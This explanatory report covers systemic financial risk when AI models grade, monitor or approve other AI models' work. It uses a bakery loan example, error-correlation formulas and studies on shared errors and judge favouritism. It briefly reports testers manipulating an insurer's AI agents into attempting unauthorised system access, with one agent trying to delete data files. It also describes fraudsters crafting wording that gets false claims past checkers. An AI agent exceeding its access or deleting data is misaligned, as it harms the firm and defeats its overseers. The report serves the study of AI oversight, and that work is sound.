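# Systemic risk when AI models check other AI models: shared errors, attacks and market shocks

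## What it means for one AI system to check another

An AI checker is an AI system that tests, grades, approves or monitors the output or behaviour of another AI system, called the checked model. Banks and other financial firms have begun to use AI checkers because their staff cannot read everything their AI systems produce. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the checked model, those mistakes get through, and if many firms use similar checkers, they get through at many firms at once.

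For example, a bakery applies to a bank for a loan and submits its accounts, tax returns and bank statements. A large language model (a model trained to produce text) uses them to draft a credit assessment, stating that revenue grew by 12% last year, debt is about twice annual earnings, the owner has never missed a payment and the business can repay the loan. A second language model compares each statement with the documents and marks it as supported or unsupported. A loan officer then sees the marked draft and decides whether to approve the loan. If every statement is marked as supported, a busy officer has little reason to open the accounts.

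The bakery and its bank are invented, but at least one real bank already uses AI to draft credit proposals. The June 2026 consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes a case study of a medium-sized regional bank. The bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small firms' documents and writes the credit narrative. The time needed for a preliminary credit proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and in all test cases it matched manual review at finding inconsistencies and possible signs of fraud. Almost one extracted item in five could still be wrong at that accuracy, which is a good reason to check the drafts. Human credit approvers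 read them at that bank, while the invented bank has handed part of that reading to a second model.

### Four arrangements

People use "checking" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what the checker receives and what happens after its verdict.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | At the example bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | A candidate model and a set of test cases, with correct answers where they exist | Scores over the whole set, as the basis for releasing, fixing or rejecting the model | The drafting model writes assessments for 500 old loan files and the checker marks them |
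| Grading of outputs | One output, the material behind it and the grading criteria | A score or a pass mark, often with a reason | The checker marks each statement about the bakery |
| Live monitoring of agents | A running record of an agent's steps, and limits on what the agent may do | An alert to a human, or a halt | The checker follows a drafting agent that fetches records by itself |
| Automated approval | An output or proposed action, and the rule for passing it | The action itself | The loan goes out once every statement passes |

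Testing before release does not always need an AI checker. A simple script can mark the answers if each question has a fixed one. According to Evident's *How to judge your model*, Bank of Singapore designed an automated benchmark of 1,000 questions to compare new models for its "know your customer" work, the checks a bank makes on who its clients are. Testers can also try to make a system misbehave. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an account of the FSB's final report of 15 October, describes a large life insurer whose testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files.

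Using a language model to grade outputs is called LLM-as-judge. A firm can use it in a pre-release test, to grade free text that a script couldn't, or on every output once the system is live. Joe Breeden, in *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services* (2025), describes a version for messages to customers. Business teams list assertions that must be true of any compliant message. The judge checks each message against the list and approves the majority, which clearly comply. Human reviewers see the doubtful ones on a dashboard.

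Monitoring concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps with limited human direction. An agent may make an error in a step that leaves no trace in the final text. Suppose the drafting agent fetches the accounts of another bakery with a similar name. The assessment will agree with the retrieved documents, so a checker that sees only those documents and the draft will pass it. A monitor that also sees the search might notice the mistake. The FSB uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for oversight in which AI raises alerts and humans stay in control.

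With automated approval, no person reviews the checker's decisions. At a large international bank in the FSB's case studies, by contrast, a fraud-detection agent proposes new rules for blocking card payments, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent, which is built on systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day, has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year were more than a fifth lower than a year earlier, which the FSB attributes partly to the agent. Replacing the analysts with a second model would be a small change in design, but it would turn this process into automated approval.

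### Why firms hand checking to a model

The simplest reason to have one AI system check another is the volume of work. An agent may take hundreds of small steps to finish a task, and any of them can go wrong. The FSB accepts that monitoring those steps may in some cases require another AI agent, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes 200 steps without an error is 0.995^200, or about 37%. Nearly two in three runs would then contain an error, and a human reviewer would have to read through 200 steps to find it.

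People are also bad at this kind of reading. Breeden notes that when errors are rare and the work is repetitive, reviewers lose attention, miss errors they did not expect, and come to rely on the machine. Banks also can't easily add reviewers. In its *Model Risk* benchmarking, Risk.net found that the teams that test models look after anywhere from a few dozen models to between 2,500 and 4,999 at one very large US bank. These teams are taking on more AI work without more resources.

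The other reason is that a language model's output may have no single correct answer to check against. A conventional credit-scoring model gives the same score each time for the same borrower, and the bank can later see whether the borrower repaid. A language model asked twice for an assessment of the bakery may write two different texts, both defensible. Parts of each text, such as last year's revenue, can be checked against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the models. But there is no ground truth for whether the owner's plan for a second shop is realistic. In such cases, according to Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), "the ruler is often another model", and that model needs testing too, for instance by comparing its marks with those of human experts and repeating the comparison whenever the model changes.

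Even a good judge checks only what its instructions cover. A judge told to compare statements with a document can approve a statement that matches the document even when the document is wrong. And a checker that works statement by statement, like the one at the example bank, cannot flag missing information, such as the fact that the bakery's lease runs out in six months.

An obvious objection is that two language models trained on similar text will have similar blind spots. Breeden takes this seriously but thinks giving the checker a list of assertions solves the problem. Breeden argues that earlier studies found shared biases because the researchers left the definitions of "compliant" and "biased" to the judge model. That is plausible for questions of interpretation, but Breeden gives no error rates. A list also specifies only what the checker looks for, so both models can still misread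 the same table in the same way.

### How common AI checkers are

More than 90% of the banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a note of 9 November to euro area finance ministers. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, mostly with limited autonomy, citing the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech by its president, Christine Lagarde, published on 1 October. Lagarde said that 5% of asset managers in a survey this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The figures for banks count any use of AI, from a writing assistant for staff to a credit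 model, so they are weak evidence of how many banks use AI to check other AI.

The best numbers on AI checkers come from Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking study of 44 banks. Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost one-third (about 14 banks, if all 44 answered) had partly automated the testing of their generative AI models, but few used LLM-as-judge for sign-off without a human. The share that uses an AI checker could be smaller, because "partly automated" may also include scripts that compare answers with a key. Some members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, are also experimenting with what it calls "AI as a judge".

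Live monitoring seems even rarer. According to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, only one respondent to the same study, a specialist European lender, keeps and reviews a complete record of its live generative models' prompts and outputs. Roughly half keep logs, mainly for audits or for investigations after problems occur.

The human who reviews the checker's work is a weaker safeguard than the low figure for autonomous sign-off suggests. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reported that only one bank in five uses tools to measure whether its human reviewers are effective. Some of the largest banks track how many errors reviewers detect and how often they escalate a case, while others rely on judgement. A bank that relies on judgement may have a loan officer at the end of every credit assessment but no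 data on how often the officer catches errors the checker missed. If the officer almost never does, the bank's approvals are effectively automated.

### Why validation has to be independent

Banks worried about bad models long before language models existed. Their main defence is validation, in which people or systems independent of a model's developers test it before and during use. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts. For a credit-scoring model, validators would check whether the design and assumptions make sense, whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid, and whether it still works as customers and markets change.

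The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Independence matters because a developer chooses the data, the assumptions and usually the first tests, so those tests are likely to miss whatever the developer overlooked while building the model. Developers also have an interest in seeing their model used. Traditionally, according to Informa Connect, a separate team therefore examined how the model was built, reran it and compared the results.

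When validators were human, a separate team more or less automatically provided a separate judgement, but this may not hold when the checkers are AI models. A validation team can answer to a different executive and still grade the drafting model with a checker from the same supplier, trained on much the same text, so the two models' errors may not be independent even though the team is. The regulators' wording allows for this possibility. They hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart, and they tell banks to watch for "common assumptions, data, or methodologies" that could affect several models at once.

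The guidance covers conventional models, however, and leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to the example bank's old credit score but not to either of its two language models. The regulators plan to ask banks for information on their use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Practitioners disagree about what the gap means. One of them, Sharma, concedes in Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* that large general-purpose models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but still wants formal validation before deployment. Sharma bases this advice on confidential test results, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence.

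### From a weak check to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads or strikes so widely that the financial system can no longer provide services such as payments, credit and insurance. A thousand bad loans at one bank are not a systemic risk if the bank has enough capital to absorb them. Nobody has traced a financial crisis to one AI system approving another's error, but it could happen in three ways.

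The first is through shared errors. Suppose the bakery sold a building last year, and both of the bank's models count the proceeds as ordinary revenue. The bakery looks financially stronger than it is, and the check passes. If forty banks use the same two models, or different models that misread accounts in the same way, all forty build up overrated loans of the same kind. No single bank sees anything unusual, because its checks found no errors, and they may all discover the problem in the same downturn.

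Shared errors can arise by accident, but people can also search for them to exploit. A fraudster who finds wording that gets false statements past one bank's checker can try it at every other bank with a similar one. Such a discovery is more valuable when more firms rely on the checker.

The last route is market reaction, which can start from any shock, including the discovery that many banks hold the same bad loans. Firms whose systems interpret news in similar ways may sell the same assets or cut the same credit lines together. Prices then fall further, which sets off more selling. This process, in which reactions to a shock make it larger, is called amplification. An AI checker meant to restrain a trading agent is of little help if it approves the sale on the same grounds as the agent. According to The Brussels Times, the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which Lagarde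 chairs, have warned that reliance on similar models could make firms react alike and reinforce price moves. The Financial Stability Board also lists market correlations among its four main AI-related vulnerabilities, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models, data and governance.

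## How the same mistake passes two models

When both models at the example bank accept a statement about the bakery, the loan officer sees it marked as supported, whether both models read the accounts correctly or both misread them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for two models accepting the same false claim. How often this happens depends on the rate at which each model accepts false claims and the correlation between the two models' errors.

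### The false-agreement formula

Consider only claims that are false. Let p1 be the share of them that the drafting model accepts and p2 the share that the checker accepts. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two models' errors. It is zero if an error by one model carries no information about whether the other also errs, and positive if the errors tend to fall on the same claims. Then:

false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

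The product p1·p2 is the rate of joint errors expected by chance. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time (10% × 5%). The term after the plus sign is the additional overlap from correlation. The quantity √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p, which is zero for a model that never errs and largest for one that errs half the time. The formula rearranges the ordinary definition of correlation, which is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

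The two error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be:

max(0, p1+p2−1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two models can share no more errors than the better one makes, and they may share none unless their error rates add up to more than 100%. If one model accepts 60% of false claims and the other 70%, at least 30% of false claims must get past both, however different the models are. Gorbett and colleagues found combined error rates above 100% in just over half of the model pairs when they took yes-or-no answers at face value, because the models answered yes too readily.

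Suppose the bank shows both models 1,000 statements about borrowers that it knows to be false. The drafting model accepts 100 and the checker accepts 50. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to accept the same 5 statements, a proportion of 0.005. With ρ at 0.3, the correlation adds 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.0196, so both accept the same 25 or so.

| Correlation between errors | False statements both accept | Share of the drafting model's 100 errors that the checker catches |
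| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 75% |
| 0.69 (the most possible here) | 50 | 50% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. A bank that tested only the checker would find that it rejects 95% of false statements, and might expect it to catch 95% of the drafting model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, it misses a quarter of those errors, five times as many as the bank might expect. In the bottom row, the drafting model accepts every false statement that the checker accepts, so the pair keeps out no more false statements than the checker would alone.

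The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example because the drafting model makes twice as many errors as the checker, so at least 50 of them are not shared. Raw correlations are therefore hard to compare between checkers. For the checker that accepts 50 false statements, a correlation of 0.3 is a little under half the maximum. For one that accepts only 10, the maximum is about 0.3, so the same correlation would mean that the drafting model shares practically all of the checker's errors.

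The formula covers only false claims, so a checker could bring p2 to zero by rejecting everything, and the loan officer would have to read every file. The formula also describes two models that judge a fixed list of claims. At the bank, the checker reads text that the drafting model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that setting, but they did not test it.

### Why errors fall on the same claims

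The two models' errors can coincide even if the models don't communicate or share a supplier, because some claims are harder than others. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 false statements are hard, perhaps because the accounts use an unusual layout, and 900 are easy. The drafting model accepts 60 of the hard ones and 40 of the easy ones. The checker accepts 40 hard ones and 10 easy ones. If the errors are independent within each group, an average of 24 hard statements (60% of 40) and less than one easy statement get past both models. The total is about 24, compared with the 5 that a bank would predict by multiplying the overall error rates, and the correlation is again about 0.3.

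Eckhardt and Lee built the first major probability model of this effect for ordinary software, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. In their model, separately written versions of a program cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others, and the dependence grows with the variation in difficulty.

Software engineers cared about this because of N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a voting mechanism compares the outputs, and the majority answer counts as correct. Some advocates also wanted testers to accept any output that two versions agreed on, without working out the answer themselves. A bank does something very similar when it relies on two language models agreeing.

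Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. In 1984 the researchers ran a million random cases through each program and compared the results with those of a trusted reference version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

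Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions give some gain in reliability over a single one. They warned that engineers cannot assume independence and have to measure how dependent the versions are, which is hard, partly because small samples are unreliable. If the bank had only 100 known false statements instead of 1,000, it would expect two or three joint errors at a correlation of 0.3, but almost 30% of the time it would see one or none and could easily conclude that its models were independent.

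### A better checker or a more different one

To reduce shared errors, a bank can look for a checker that makes fewer mistakes or one whose mistakes differ from the drafting model's. The table compares some replacements for the checker in the example, keeping the same drafting model.

| Checker | False statements it accepts, of 1,000 | Correlation | Overlap from chance | Overlap from correlation | Both accept |
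| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50 | 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Less correlated | 50 | 0.2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| More accurate | 25 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 14 | 17 |
| Less correlated, less accurate | 80 | 0.2 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Less correlated, much less accurate | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Halving the checker's error rate helps slightly more than cutting the correlation by a third. The error rate affects both the chance overlap and, through the square root, the correlation part, so lowering it reduces both. Lowering the correlation reduces only the correlation part. If the less correlated model is also less accurate, the gain can nearly vanish, as with the checker that accepts 80 false statements, or become a loss, as with the one that accepts 100.

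High accuracy also guarantees a limit on how many false statements get through, which a low correlation does not. A checker that accepts 10 of the 1,000 false statements lets through at most 10, even if the drafting model shares all its errors. A checker that accepts 100 would need its errors to be fully independent of the drafting model's to match that worst case.

Improving accuracy doesn't always help more than reducing correlation, though. Halving the correlation to 0.15 would leave about 15 shared errors, fewer than halving the error rate would. As both models become more accurate, correlation also accounts for a larger share of the errors they still have in common. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, where error rates were fairly high, it accounted for about half of false agreement, compared with four fifths in the original credit example. Even if both models accepted only 1% of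 false statements, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of shared errors per 10,000 false statements to about 31, compared with 1 if their errors were independent.

### Why more judges add little

A bank could also add checkers and let them vote. The case for this goes back to the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. As the group grows (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of nine.

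Voters who never speak to each other can still fail the independence condition, because common causes also make their votes correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, a shared methodology and shared concepts among these common causes. Nine jurors who all hear the same convincing liar will tend to go wrong together even if they vote in secret, and so will nine language models that read the same misleading set of accounts.

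A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, puts a number on the loss. Suppose k judges make errors of equal variance (a measure of spread), written σ². If the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/k. If every pair has correlation φ (phi), the variance of the average is σ²(1+(k−1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance:

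effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)·φ)

In practice, φ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, five judges would be worth just under 2.0 votes and a hundred would be worth 2.5. As k grows, the result approaches a limit of 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. If φ were 0.2, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 votes and the limit would be 5.

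The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a second method that does not need this assumption and got almost the same number, 2.16. Kohli's φ covers errors on every kind of item, while the false-agreement formula counts only false claims, so a bank cannot simply use φ as ρ in that formula. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that correlation can differ between good and bad cases. A bank's judges could be fairly independent on sound loan files but make the same mistakes on unsound ones.

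Li and Hai also calculated how shared influences limit Condorcet's result that a majority vote approaches certainty as judges are added. In their model, each judge's verdict depends partly on a factor that all the judges share and partly on one of its own. Adding judges averages out the individual factors but not the shared one. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation between their underlying scores is 0.5, adding judges lowers the error rate of a majority vote from 20% towards about 12%, but no lower, however large the panel.

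An average correlation still leaves out something a bank would want to know, which is how often every judge is wrong at once. Take three checkers and 100 false statements. Each checker accepts 20, and each pair has 10 in common, so every pairwise correlation is 0.375 and the panel is worth 1.7 effective votes. This is compatible with two very different panels:

- The three checkers all accept the same 10 statements, and each accepts 10 more that the others reject. A majority vote lets 10 false statements through, and so does a rule that all three must accept.
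- Each pair has its own 10 statements in common, and no statement gets past all three. A majority vote now lets 30 through, which is worse than using one checker alone, while the unanimity rule lets none through.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models cannot determine how often all of them fail together. That rate limits any system that picks one of its models' answers, because no voting rule can select a correct answer that no model gave. In Chen's data on mathematics problems, all the models failed together about two and a half times as often as a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted.

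### What a bank can learn without ground truth

All of these calculations need a set of claims that the bank already knows to be false. On a new loan file, it has only the models' verdicts. Suppose three judges each give a credit assessment 8 out of 10. The assessment may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have been overrated by 3 points by all three judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores can't distinguish such cases, because adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, scores therefore cannot reveal an error that all judges share. Measuring how much the judges disagree doesn't help, because a shared error doesn't change the differences between their scores.

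Disagreement is still useful for finding errors that the models do not share. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable the second model rated its words. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, the second will also rate the wrong answer as probable, and the measure will stay low.

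Asking a model related questions and looking for contradictions can expose some shared errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this approach for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction does not show which.

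Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to two models. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and put both claims to each model separately. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The researchers call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor. It can be measured without knowing which claims are true, and the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower than this floor.

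One of the pairs consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. Anyone can find the 6 shared errors without doing the arithmetic, by looking for pairs where both models accepted both claims. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Its answers are consistent, so they look like correct answers.

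The bakery's sale of its building would produce this kind of hidden error. Both models count the proceeds as revenue, so both wrongly accept "revenue rose last year" and reject "revenue did not rise last year", without contradicting themselves.

Gorbett and colleagues proved that, without ground truth or further assumptions, no method can guarantee a higher minimum for false agreement than the consistency floor. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If the two models in the example got the other 90 pairs right, that share would be 100%. The bank would then know from the verdicts alone only that false agreement was between 6% and 100%.

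The share of errors that the floor accounts for depends on how the models fail. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. A model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the floor can be close to zero even when the shared errors remain. A high floor therefore proves there is a problem, but a low one is only weak evidence that two models are safe to pair.

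Even that proof depends on how carefully the bank writes the pairs. "The owner has missed a payment" and "the owner has made every payment this year" look like opposites, but both are true of an owner who last missed one two years ago. Two models that accepted both statements would be right, but the bank would wrongly count this as a shared error.

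## How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers count shared errors by testing models on questions with known answers, a check a bank cannot run when its two models review a new loan file. In these tests, models from different companies chose the same wrong answer far more often than by chance, and a panel of nine judges never clearly beat its best member. However, most of the tests used short questions with fixed answers, and few involved financial work.

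### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using their existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among those options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

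Two models can share errors more often than random choice would predict even if they have little in common. Both may well pick the same wrong option if it is a popular misconception. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. Across all questions, the pairs gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of Helm and 17.7% of the Hugging Face set, according to Gorbett and colleagues.

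More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. They can still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two models are both wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer to half of them, so they share 100 errors. If their successors are both wrong on 80 questions and agree on 70% of those, they share 56. The newer pair is safer overall, but a check that looks for disagreement will miss a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

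Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, a task more like reading a loan file than taking a multiple-choice test. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and measured how far each model's ratings were from the human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these deviations was about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method. If the human rater was too harsh on one CV, both models will look too generous on it, which raises the correlation even if neither model made a mistake.

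### Judges give higher marks to similar models

Shared errors distort the marks that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each provider and graded all the others against its answers. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges overrated models from their own provider by an especially large amount.

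To find out whether this depends on the provider or on how alike two models are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), for a total of about 65%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure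 also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once without the options. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that had answered the multiple-choice version more as they had, with an average correlation of 0.84. Good models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed positive for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as right 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice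 version, at 51% against 41%.

A judge that marks from its own knowledge will pass any answer it would have given itself, including wrong ones, so this favouritism may not involve a preference for a familiar style. The bank's checker can compare the draft with the bakery's accounts, which should protect it from errors in its own knowledge, but it could still misread the accounts in the same way as the drafting model.

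Using CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, the researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. Both studies used multiple-choice benchmarks, so the trend could arise because the strongest models increasingly fail on the same flawed or misleading questions.

### What a panel of judges is worth

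Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A family is a group of models that one developer builds along similar lines. Each model did four tasks. The first two used different sets of sentence pairs, and the model decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. In the third task it picked the better of two explanations for an event, and in the fourth the better of two chatbot answers. For the first three tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

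| Task (1,000 items each) | Effective votes, nine models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct | Effective votes, ten simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 4.78 |
| Better explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 4.03 |
| Better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | not measured |

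The best single model matched the panel on the first task and beat it on the other three. On the first task, all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, but 9% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Kohli also found that rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers changed the effective number of votes little. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell too. Statistical methods that weight some judges more heavily than others didn't solve the problem either. The best of the stable ones closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

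The human figures in the table, which make people look about twice as independent as models, come from simulated panels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random in proportion to the votes of the 100 people. If 70 of them had said that one sentence followed from the other, each draw had a 70% chance of giving that label. This method treats people as interchangeable strangers, but a bank's credit officers may share training and habits. The comparison also favours people because their majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The human advantage may be real, but we can't tell from these numbers how large it would be among reviewers at a bank.

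A larger panel barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three human-labelled tasks and again found about two effective votes, between 1.97 and 2.23. The panel estimated the spread of human opinion only as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and adding more models with similar errors would improve this little. On a third measure, which counts how varied the errors are, the panel was worth 4.2 to 6.5 people. The smallest of these numbers matters most to a bank that wants to know whether a statement is true, because varied errors don't help if the panel's average is still wrong.

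### Does a different model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using a checker from a different developer avoids shared errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims from five datasets, covering subjects such as general facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

The researchers took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for two of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for the same family and 0.35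 for different families, while the share of false claims that both accepted was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The differences between individual pairs were much larger, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A bank would learn far more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking that they come from different developers. Some of the apparent benefit of combining models from different families could come from their different sizes. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the drop in correlation was no longer statistically clear.

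Probes reduced shared errors. After the researchers adjusted the yes-or-no answers to accept as many claims as the probes did, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims through their answers and 9.1% through probes. Nearly all of the reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because only they were trained on labelled examples. A bank that uses a model over the internet usually can't use probes, because it can't read the model's activations.

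### When mixed panels do better

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the interest in mixed panels. It found that, on six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli's results are consistent with this, because Kohli compared the panel with its own best member. On the first set of sentence pairs, Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel reached 72.0%. A bank with no answer key to identify the best judge would gain from using the panel's vote.

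A recent test at Amazon used a task similar to that of the example bank's checker. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a product's description supports, contradicts or leaves open a stated attribute, such as its colour. They combined seven model families with three prompts to make 21 judges and took a majority vote on each of 12,726 artificial listings. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but no single judge beat the panel. Three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with different prompts.

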